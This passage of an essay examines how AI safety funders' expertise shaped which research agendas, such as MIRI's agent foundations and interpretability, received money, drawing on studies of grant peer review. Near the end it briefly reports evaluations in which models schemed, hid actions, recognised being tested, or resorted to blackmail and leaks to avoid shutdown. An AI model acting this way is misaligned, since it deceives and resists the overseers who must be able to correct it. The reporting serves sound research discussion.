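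Funding for agent foundations is even harder to estimate because the largest grants to MIRI were for general support. The four that Open Philanthropy recommended between 2016 and 2020 total about $14.6 million, including other donors' share of the last one. But MIRI says its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new set of engineering-heavy research directions. The actual figure must lie between $0.5 million (the 2016 grant alone) and $14.6 million (all four grants), because some of MIRI's staff worked on agent foundations throughout.

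Estimates differ even on the size of Open Philanthropy's technical budget. For 2024, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds about $28 million in the grants database, while Mendel put the figure at $40 million and Berger at $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money is also hard to break down by agenda. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 organisations recommended that year from their websites and found that AI received about 86 per cent of roughly $34 million, but it did not divide the AI money by agenda.

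Governments supplied almost four-fifths of the recorded money for evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. This money came mainly through new institutes in Canada, Australia, the EU and the United States. The dataset records only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which is probably too low, but philanthropic grantmakers' backgrounds cannot explain why the Canadian government set aside $36.5 million.

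### The critics' case

In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a contributor who writes as plex argued in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's choices followed from what its staff could judge. He praised its transparency and the size of its giving, but thought it put too much money into evaluations, interpretability and academics whose work "can't possibly scale to strong superintelligence", and relied too much on credentials and other outward signs of worth.

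He argued that nobody can safely test whether an AI system would kill people once it recognised that it was strong enough to take over, so researchers have to reason correctly about such systems before anyone builds one. He distinguished between a theory of change, which works back from a good outcome to the steps that would produce it, and a theory of action, which picks a next step that looks reasonable in the current situation. He thought much of the funded work had only a theory of action.

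A funder who accepts this needs staff who can follow and criticise long arguments about systems that don't yet exist. Without them, a grantmaker can judge an unfamiliar argument only by who wrote it. Such staff are very rare, and plex wanted Open Philanthropy to hire some so that it could evaluate conceptual research on its technical merit. He similarly worried that Schmidt Sciences was limiting itself to academics with good credentials, a group that did not overlap much with the people who understood the problem best.

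The 2025 call gives his argument some support, since its criteria for conceptual research were mostly about the applicant.

After three calls with Coefficient Giving, plex changed part of his diagnosis. In a comment under *Three positive updates*, he wrote that the organisation was able to fund the work he had in mind, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the necessary technical understanding. He guessed that one grantmaker with that understanding could roughly double the money going to very well-chosen projects. He had sent the funder the names of about ten people, many of whom did not want to leave their research but would have accepted a regranting budget.

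This is close to what Mendel and his colleague had said about neglected areas, except that plex was confident he knew which area mattered most. He had skimmed about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants but did not publish a classification of them or a list of better proposals it had turned down. He had helped raise about $2 million for organisations and disclosed that some of these funders had supported his friends and projects he had helped with.

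His proposed remedy also has an unresolved difficulty, because somebody at Coefficient Giving would have to recognise the grantmaker who "deeply gets it", and by his account most of the staff lack the knowledge to do so. They could rely on plex's list, but then they would be deferring to him. Someone who shared the 2016 advisors' outlook could also reply that the grantmakers do understand the arguments and find them unconvincing. Collins's classification cannot settle which description is right, because each side would name a different field as the relevant one.

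### The case for giving such agendas less

A funder can decline to support agent foundations for reasons other than the researchers' credentials. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong about why the field neglects its hardest problems, one commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regularly checking it against reality. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are a vast number of similar-looking ones that miss something essential. Physicists can usually run an experiment to find out which kind of model they have. When they can't, as with string theory, they argue for decades about whether the work deserves more funding.

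The same commenter complained that several theoretical agendas looked exactly the same after large language models arrived as they had before. If a theory is meant to apply to any intelligent system, whatever its design and training, nothing people learn about actual systems can correct it. The commenter admitted putting this unfairly and made exceptions for several theoretical approaches.

Other contributors replied that any mathematical model is only as useful as its fit to the situation, and that experiments on current systems need theory too. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether an AI model is deceiving its users first has to say what it would mean for the model itself to deceive, which is a conceptual question. Finding internal activity connected with deception is not enough, because that activity might represent someone else's lies. One contributor who worked on language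 models thought everyone in interpretability would eventually have to answer some version of this conceptual question.

I would put more weight on the first argument as advice to a funder than as a verdict on the research.

A donor who funds theoretical work that produces no feedback can't use results to decide when to stop or to tell good groups from bad ones. This is a stronger reason to keep grants modest than to give nothing, since the theory may still turn out to be needed. Experimental work has the same problem. As plex pointed out, the result that matters, whether advanced AI goes well, will come too late to guide anyone's grants. Experimenters get frequent feedback about current models, but they have to hope that it carries over to advanced AI.

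### Research and advocacy

The former head of a group that lobbied the US Congress on AI safety made a related complaint about policy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the funders' grantmaking teams. He argued that people with research backgrounds find research proposals easier to appreciate and may be friendly with the applicants. He thought the field therefore kept paying for policy ideas when it already had a dozen that nobody was turning into legislation.

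This is the colleague's point about Mendel applied to a different kind of work. But the two ratios are only suggestive. Both could reflect who wants to work on AI governance, and the writer had an interest in the answer because his own group had depended on such donors.

He proposed that AI safety funders adopt a written scoring system similar to the one he had used for five years as a referee of grants for homelessness services. Judges there awarded fixed numbers of points for stated achievements, and applicants could see the scores. AI safety funders could still overrule a score if they explained why. He sent a draft to the five largest institutional donors. Several people corrected details, but he said none of the corrections affected his main claim that funders judged most governance applications informally. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call did have written criteria, so his complaint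 fits governance better than technical research.

### Limits set by the donor

Donors' preferences, as well as grantmakers' backgrounds, may explain these gaps. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which withdrew from several areas in 2024. Critics say the excluded subjects include right-leaning policy groups, the welfare of AI systems, and community-building among rationalists (the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays). According to one commenter, Good Ventures withdrew because Moskovitz feels responsible for what he funds and did not want to keep paying for work he didn't endorse.

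In these areas a grantmaker's expertise makes no difference, because the donor has already decided. plex accepted that Moskovitz was entitled to make that decision, but wanted the staff to publish a list of the grants they would otherwise have recommended, so that other donors could fund them.

The limits explain more about which advocacy was funded than about which technical research was. A ban on groups willing to work with the political right excludes a good deal of lobbying in Washington, and none of the subjects on the critics' list is a technical agenda. The donor's influence may also be weakening. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all causes, though this was only about a fifth of its giving.

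Theorists may have been affected indirectly. The Long-Term Future Fund had long been one of the main sources of money for individual researchers. In 2025 plex guessed that it was giving away little because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting it, and he asked the fund's staff to correct him if he was wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was better suited to organisations, and somebody familiar with its process counted only about four individuals among those it funded in that round. A shortage of money for individuals most hurts agendas whose researchers have no institution, as was the case for agent foundations by then.

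### What the companies paid for

AI companies have probably done more than any foundation to determine which technical agendas grew. Chris Olah, one of the four advisors in the 2016 review, published an influential series on the inner workings of neural networks in 2020, and much of the best-known interpretability research since then has come from Anthropic. By May 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in its audits of models before release. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that one such audit found signs in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1 per cent in ordinary use.

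Investors have also funded interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in one round, many times the grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records for the whole agenda. Part of what looks like a shortage of money for interpretability is therefore only a shortage of grants, because companies pay many of the field's salaries.

Learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop, grew even faster. Papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because developers adopted it as a standard way to train commercial models. Two of the agendas closest to the 2016 advisors' own interests flourished. Companies had commercial reasons to want both, so this growth may not reflect favouritism by a funder that listened to those advisors.

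Company support can also end abruptly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team studying how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after the team's two leaders left, although no grantmaker had judged the agenda unsound.

A mathematician who wanted to work on agent foundations could go to MIRI or find a grant, whereas someone trained in interpretability could choose among companies, start-ups and universities. That difference affects how many proposals a funder sees and how many researchers can vouch for them, even if the funder's staff have no preference between the two fields.

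### What happened to agent foundations

Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020. MIRI (2024) says that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving towards public awareness and governance research in 2023. This timing doesn't fit the idea that sceptical grantmakers deprived agent foundations of money, because the research shrank just after the funding peaked.

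MIRI's own leaders decided to part ways with its agent foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that its work would yield significant results in time. MIRI first considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding. The team's members, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

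A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter welcomed the split, and thought it would let MIRI take more risks in its advocacy without tying those risks to the research, and might make the research easier to fund. But in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The decision about the team, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year.

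In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a donor asked why anybody should support MIRI over other organisations. One employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That influence would be a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the team found a way to make a system safe.

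Since then, researchers in the area have had to look to funders with wider interests. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call allowed for basic research on agency, but set a high bar for it. The UK's Alignment Project funds game theory and the theory of computation, which overlap with agent foundations, though plex wanted it to add agent foundations as a separate area. Tsimerman's institute may attract mathematicians to similar questions. None of these replaces MIRI, which employed a team to work on the agenda for years without requiring a new proposal for each project.

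Grantmakers' backgrounds probably matter more to agent foundations research now than they did before 2024. MIRI could once spend general support on whatever research its leaders believed in, but an independent researcher has to persuade a grantmaker that a particular piece of mathematics is worth funding.

### The 2016 verdict after ten years

Open Philanthropy's advisors agreed in 2016 that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. That period runs until 2036, and people still disagree about what would count as transformative. But deep learning has clearly become the way people build the most advanced systems. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, and GPT-5.5 did so later that month.

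The advisors were therefore right about the kind of system that mattered, and this was the judgement they were best qualified to make, since it concerned their own field. MIRI's leaders later agreed with part of the conclusion when they decided that agent foundations would not produce results soon enough. They did not conclude that the problems were unimportant, or that experiments on neural networks would solve them.

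It remains unsettled whether anybody can make very capable systems safe without a principled theory of how they reason. MIRI warned in 2017 that a system might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. In December 2024 Apollo Research found that five of six leading models would scheme in its tests, and in June 2025 Anthropic reported that some of 16 models it stress-tested resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. OpenAI and Apollo later trained models against such behaviour, which reduced hidden actions about thirtyfold but did not eliminate them.

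These results support MIRI's concern more than its method. The researchers discovered the behaviour by experimenting on neural networks, without needing a theory of logical uncertainty. They also created the situations deliberately, so the results don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Still, the training only partly succeeded, as someone who shared MIRI's pessimism would have expected.

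Theorists also dispute how closely today's systems resemble the agents that MIRI studied. When OpenAI released models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer, some saw a return to explicit search, in which a system generates options and picks the best. If they were right, theories of ideal agents might apply after all. An alignment researcher replied that thinking for longer is very different from having an explicit goal that someone could find inside the system and replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative systems would have such a goal, but was uncertain about the superintelligent systems that might follow. The 2016 verdict is therefore better supported for the systems people are building now than for those that worried MIRI most.

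The advisors are also hard to treat as neutral forecasters. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Olah helped to establish interpretability, and Christiano worked on learning from human feedback. They helped to draw safety researchers towards deep learning, though they did not make it succeed on their own. Nobody knows what agent foundations would have produced with the same number of talented people. But MIRI received far more from Open Philanthropy than the 2016 assessment alone would have justified, and its own leaders still lost confidence in the work.

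The outcome also doesn't show that the grants were a mistake. Dewey gave the agenda about a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly, so he thought it would probably disappoint. One disappointing result isn't enough to tell whether the true chance was 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

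## What other research funders show about judging outside one's field

Nobody has run a controlled test of whether AI safety grantmakers judge worse as proposals get further from their own field. Economists and psychologists have run such tests on other funders, mostly in medicine, where there are thousands of applications and researchers can follow the results for years.

### Distance and novelty

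In the cleanest experiment, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*) changed the first round of an American medical school's competition for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10. About a third of these reviewers had published on the disease area, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names.

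Funders normally choose reviewers to suit the proposal. If specialists give low marks, they may have received weaker proposals. Assigning proposals to reviewers at random removes this explanation.

To measure distance, Boudreau and colleagues used the keywords that librarians assign to medical papers from a fixed list of 26,579. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 of them. If **p** is a list of ones and zeros showing which keywords a proposal has, and **r** counts how often each keyword appears on a reviewer's own papers, the closeness of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

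**p·r** / (|**p**| |**r**|).

This is zero for a reviewer who has never published under any of the proposal's keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for differences between proposals and for how generous each reviewer was, reviewers scored the proposals furthest from their own work about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, which is about half of the remaining standard deviation.

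Self-interest is a poor explanation for why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, because scores changed gradually with distance and did not drop suddenly for direct competitors. If ignorance were the only cause, scores from distant reviewers would have been more scattered, and they were not. Boudreau and colleagues think most readers can see a proposal's merits, but mainly specialists notice its technical problems.

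It is less certain that the specialists were right. Nobody knew which proposals were good, so the experiment could not check scores against results. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150. Removing some of the random variation from the specialists' rankings made them differ even more from the general average, but only among the better proposals. This is indirect evidence that specialists noticed differences that others missed.

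This result implies that a foundation's grantmakers may miss flaws in proposals outside their home field and rate them too generously. If a specialist scores one application and a generalist scores another, the second may win because of who read it.

However, Open Philanthropy's advisors judged MIRI harshly even though agent foundations was fairly far from their own work. The experiment's second result may fit that case better. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth scored markedly worse. MIRI's problems often belonged to no academic subfield, so its papers would probably have counted as highly novel.

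The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize which reviewers scored a proposal but not how novel the proposal was, and they had the necessary background data for only 689 of the scores. They controlled for the applicants' publications and the features of the proposals, but they could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

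### Knowledge and favouritism

Specialists may also want their own subject to be funded. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses committees of working scientists to score grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area.

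In a draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li explains how to tell expertise from bias. Being close to the reviewer's field should help good applications and hurt bad ones if the reviewer knows more about nearby work, but should help both equally if the reviewer merely favours it.

She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists cite good researchers more often, so she could not simply compare applicants who had been cited with those who had not. But each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar records but less influence. She could therefore compare two applicants who had each been cited by three members of the same committee, where two of the three were permanent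 for one applicant and only one was for the other. Any difference in how the applicants fared should come from the influence of the people who knew their work.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research, and publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She matched application titles to papers by the same applicant that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

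In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Committees were also considerably better at telling good applications from bad when a permanent member worked in the area. Ignoring these relationships would have lowered the quality of the research the NIH funded by 2 to 3 per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published estimate as around 3 per cent. Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so the advantage is small.

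The draft includes a simple model of how much favouritism a funder should tolerate. Let *U* be the value of the best alternative use of the money. An impartial reviewer recommends a proposal when its expected quality is above *U*. A reviewer who also gains *B* when their own field is funded recommends it when its expected quality is above *U* − *B*. If *U* is 6 and *B* is 1, a committee that follows this reviewer's advice will fund some proposals worth between 5 and 6 that it should have refused. Following the advice may still be better than ignoring it, because the reviewer also screens out everything below 5. Once *B* is large enough, the recommendation carries too little information, so the committee should ignore it.

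Open Philanthropy was in this position when it consulted Amodei and Christiano about a grant to OpenAI, where both worked. Li's results are a reason not to exclude such people automatically. But the results come from committees of dozens of people, most of whom had no tie to any given applicant. An advisor who is one of four, or a grantmaker who is the only specialist on a small team, has far more influence. Nobody has measured *B* in AI safety.

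Closeness lowered scores in the medical school study but raised the chance of funding in the NIH study. Boudreau and colleagues suggest the difference may be because NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together. Specialists may be the harshest judges of a proposal on paper and still be its best advocates in a meeting, where they can speak up for work they know. Mendel's colleague described something similar when he said Mendel felt more comfortable defending proposals in interpretability and theory.

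### How far reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues recreated the NIH's review procedure to find out whether reviewers agree about the same application. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications, in several panels that met and discussed them as usual. Slides published by the NIH (2017) give the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

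| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers, before discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel, after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels, after discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. Agreement within a panel was therefore weak evidence that another group of equally qualified people would have reached the same view. Open Philanthropy's advisors and staff met for a day in 2016 before settling their opinion of MIRI, and the recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund also talk before they finish their valuations.

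The test was hard because the NIH had eventually funded all the applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded one batch at once and the other after revision. The reviewers therefore had to separate excellent applications from good ones, and might have agreed more readily about bad ones. In a later experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 applications, half of which the NIH had turned down, and agreement was still low.

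Reviewers seem to agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers on whether an application was good enough to fund. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications and 33 to 35 per cent of the best. Pairs with more expertise in the subject agreed no more often than pairs with less.

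*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The researchers had published their predictions and methods before running the analysis. One prediction was that experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree with one another more than general panel members did, but the experts agreed slightly less.

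This doesn't prove that the experts judged worse. Two specialists may disagree because each has noticed a different real problem, while two outsiders may agree because both have missed those problems. The funders had also matched reviewers to applications instead of assigning them at random. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a funder can settle a dispute by asking more specialized people. Only about 3 per cent of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently further from the consensus than others, so replacing those reviewers would not have helped much. Hesselberg and colleagues were more hopeful about clearer criteria, though they expected only small gains.

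More reviewers would help. If the scores of single reviewers have a reliability of *r*, meaning the share of the variation that comes from the applications themselves, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.26 for single reviewers at the Austrian Science Fund. Three such reviewers together reach 0.51, and nine are needed to reach the usual standard of 0.75. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from one investigator and one other person. Two independent reviewers as consistent as the Austrian ones would reach 0.41, but an approver who has read the investigator's write-up is not independent.

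Reviewers who see one another's opinions may also give too much weight to the critical ones. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored projects, saw other people's scores and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing harsh ones than to raise it after seeing generous ones. How close the other evaluators' fields were to their own made no measurable difference. If managers at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund behave like these evaluators, a critical assessment by the principal investigator will sway the other managers whether or not the investigator knows the subject.

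### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers have compared scores with what the grants later produced. Among 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, those scored one standard deviation worse had about 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications, after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, experience, past grants and institution. The reviewers were therefore learning something from the proposals that they could not have got from a CV.

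Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants had scores that would no longer be good enough for funding. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had ranked in the top 20 per cent of applications and found that the score explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. When they compared a grant with more citations than the median to one with fewer, the more cited grant had the better score about 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Among grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

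Both findings can be true because better-scored grants do better on average, but individual results vary too much for the score to predict any one of them well. Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers should pick out the top fifth of applications and let a lottery or the agency's priorities decide among them. They had argued for a lottery before this analysis. Their sample also included only strong applications that had won funding, and this narrow range makes the scores look less predictive.

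Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review, including studies of journals, conferences and funders. He concluded that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and that judgements depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Many attempts to improve the process changed reviewers' behaviour but had little effect on their verdicts. The chapter is an early draft, and Boudreau led the medical-school experiment himself. However, Fang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about filtering from different data.

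### Managers who can overrule reviewers

An organisation can also treat reviews as advice and let one technically trained person decide, as the US energy research agency ARPA-E and Britain's ARIA do. ARPA-E's programme directors design research programmes and manage the projects in them. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) notes that the directors have wide autonomy, and that the agency considers what a project could achieve if it succeeded instead of simply following the reviewers' ranking.

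Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to compare the projects its directors chose with those that the reviewers' scores alone would have selected. Directors tended to pick proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers had called "creative". An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, adds that this preference was especially strong when at least one reviewer thought highly of the proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation uses a formula that favours the same kind of applicant.

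Averaging reviewers' scores tends to have the opposite effect. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so an agency that ranks proposals by average score will fund fewer novel ones. If most reviewers also undervalue very novel work, as the medical-school experiment suggests, adding more reviewers will not correct the error. The earlier calculation about five committee members assumed that their judgments were as likely to be too high as too low.

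Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in short-term performance from the directors' choices. This result is modest because it does not show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have, and an agency that wants to transform energy technology can't judge itself on its projects' first few years. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney invests for a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

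ARPA-E's directors always had the reviewers' opinions. If one reviewer was enthusiastic and three were not, a director could read their reasons and decide whom to believe. Dewey did something similar with the reviews of MIRI's papers. A grantmaker who approves a project after a few calls has the same freedom as an ARPA-E director but no reviews to consult.

Putting strong researchers in charge of judging people seems to help. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* studies Italy's national system for academic promotion, which assigns evaluators at random. Committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations. The evaluators published less while they served, a sacrifice that Coefficient Giving's technical team also asks of its recruits. The candidates were academics with track records, so the finding is more relevant to choosing whom to fund than to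 choosing a research agenda.

### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

The best-known philanthropic case of referred expertise is that of Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin who had written a textbook on electromagnetism with the physicist Max Mason. Mason became president of the Rockefeller Foundation, and in 1932 Weaver joined him there as director for the natural sciences. Weaver had no training in biology, but he persuaded the foundation to concentrate its science money on it. In the foundation's report for 1938, he called the new field "molecular biology".

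Weaver's background in physics had convinced him that exact measurement would advance biology as it had the other natural sciences. The foundation paid for work with the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution fast enough to separate its large molecules, and with X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal or fibre. It also supported the use of isotopes to trace chemicals through the body. Weaver could follow what these methods measured and why a chemist or physicist would trust them.

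Weaver needed other people to tell him which biological questions were worth asking and who was good at answering them. Frank Blair Hanson, a zoologist, worked under him, and the foundation's officers spent much of their time visiting laboratories and asking leading scientists about one another. Weaver thus chose the direction largely from his own background and left much of the judgement of individual biologists to advisors. Dewey relied on his advisors more than Weaver did, because they shaped his view of the agenda itself.

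Historians disagree about how much Weaver achieved. Robert Kohler portrays him as an effective manager who gave scattered projects a common purpose. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation had received too much credit, because it favoured bringing physicists' techniques into biology over supporting new biological ideas. Her evidence includes the foundation's refusal to fund an institute for a more theoretical biology, which Joseph Needham and others at Cambridge had proposed. Other historians disputed her reading. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), accepted that the foundation had great influence but traced its programme partly to an interest in controlling human behaviour.

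Abir-Am's complaint resembles the one MIRI's supporters make about Open Philanthropy. In both cases, a funder whose judgement came from a successful technical field preferred work that used that field's methods, and gave less to theorists who thought those methods didn't address the main problem. Molecular biology's later success doesn't settle the argument about Weaver, because nobody knows what Needham's institute would have found, or how soon physicists would have turned to biology without the foundation's money.

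### What carries over to AI safety

Even the outsiders at the medical school were accomplished medical researchers. Boudreau and colleagues compare the distances they studied to those between subfields of one science, and warn that they tested neither wider gaps nor laypeople. The step from machine learning to agent foundations is probably larger than any in their data, and Karnofsky in 2012 would have been outside the range they studied. The extra 0.9 points for distance therefore can't be applied to a foundation's staff. At longer distances, scores might even fall, since a reader who can't see a proposal's merits has no reason to be generous.

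The studies that check judgements against results are harder to apply to AI safety. Li and Fang's group could count citations, and ARPA-E's projects can lead to patents or companies. In AI safety, citation counts mostly reflect how many people work on a subject. By that measure, an interpretability grant would tend to look better than an agent foundations grant, regardless of which did more to prevent a disaster. Citation counts have the same fault in medicine, but there people can eventually see whether a treatment works.

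The findings on reviewer agreement don't depend on such a measure, and the problem they describe is probably worse in AI safety. Boudreau argues in his 2026 review that specialists in mature fields judge alike because they share training and conventions, and that this agreement breaks down near the limits of what is known. NIH reviewers had those shared conventions and still agreed very little about good applications. Machine-learning researchers, mathematicians and philosophers judging an alignment agenda share fewer conventions. A foundation can reasonably trust its advisors to catch a broken proof or an experiment that can't work, as the reviewer of MIRI's paper on delays did, but it has much less reason to trust them to rank the sound agendas.

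A large funder could repeat Boudreau and colleagues' medical-school experiment, because it doesn't require knowing which proposals are good. The funder could remove applicants' names from short first-stage applications, like those in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and send them to a few randomly chosen investigators and advisors. The results would show whether people with a background in machine learning give theory lower scores, and by how much, but not whether the lower scores are justified.
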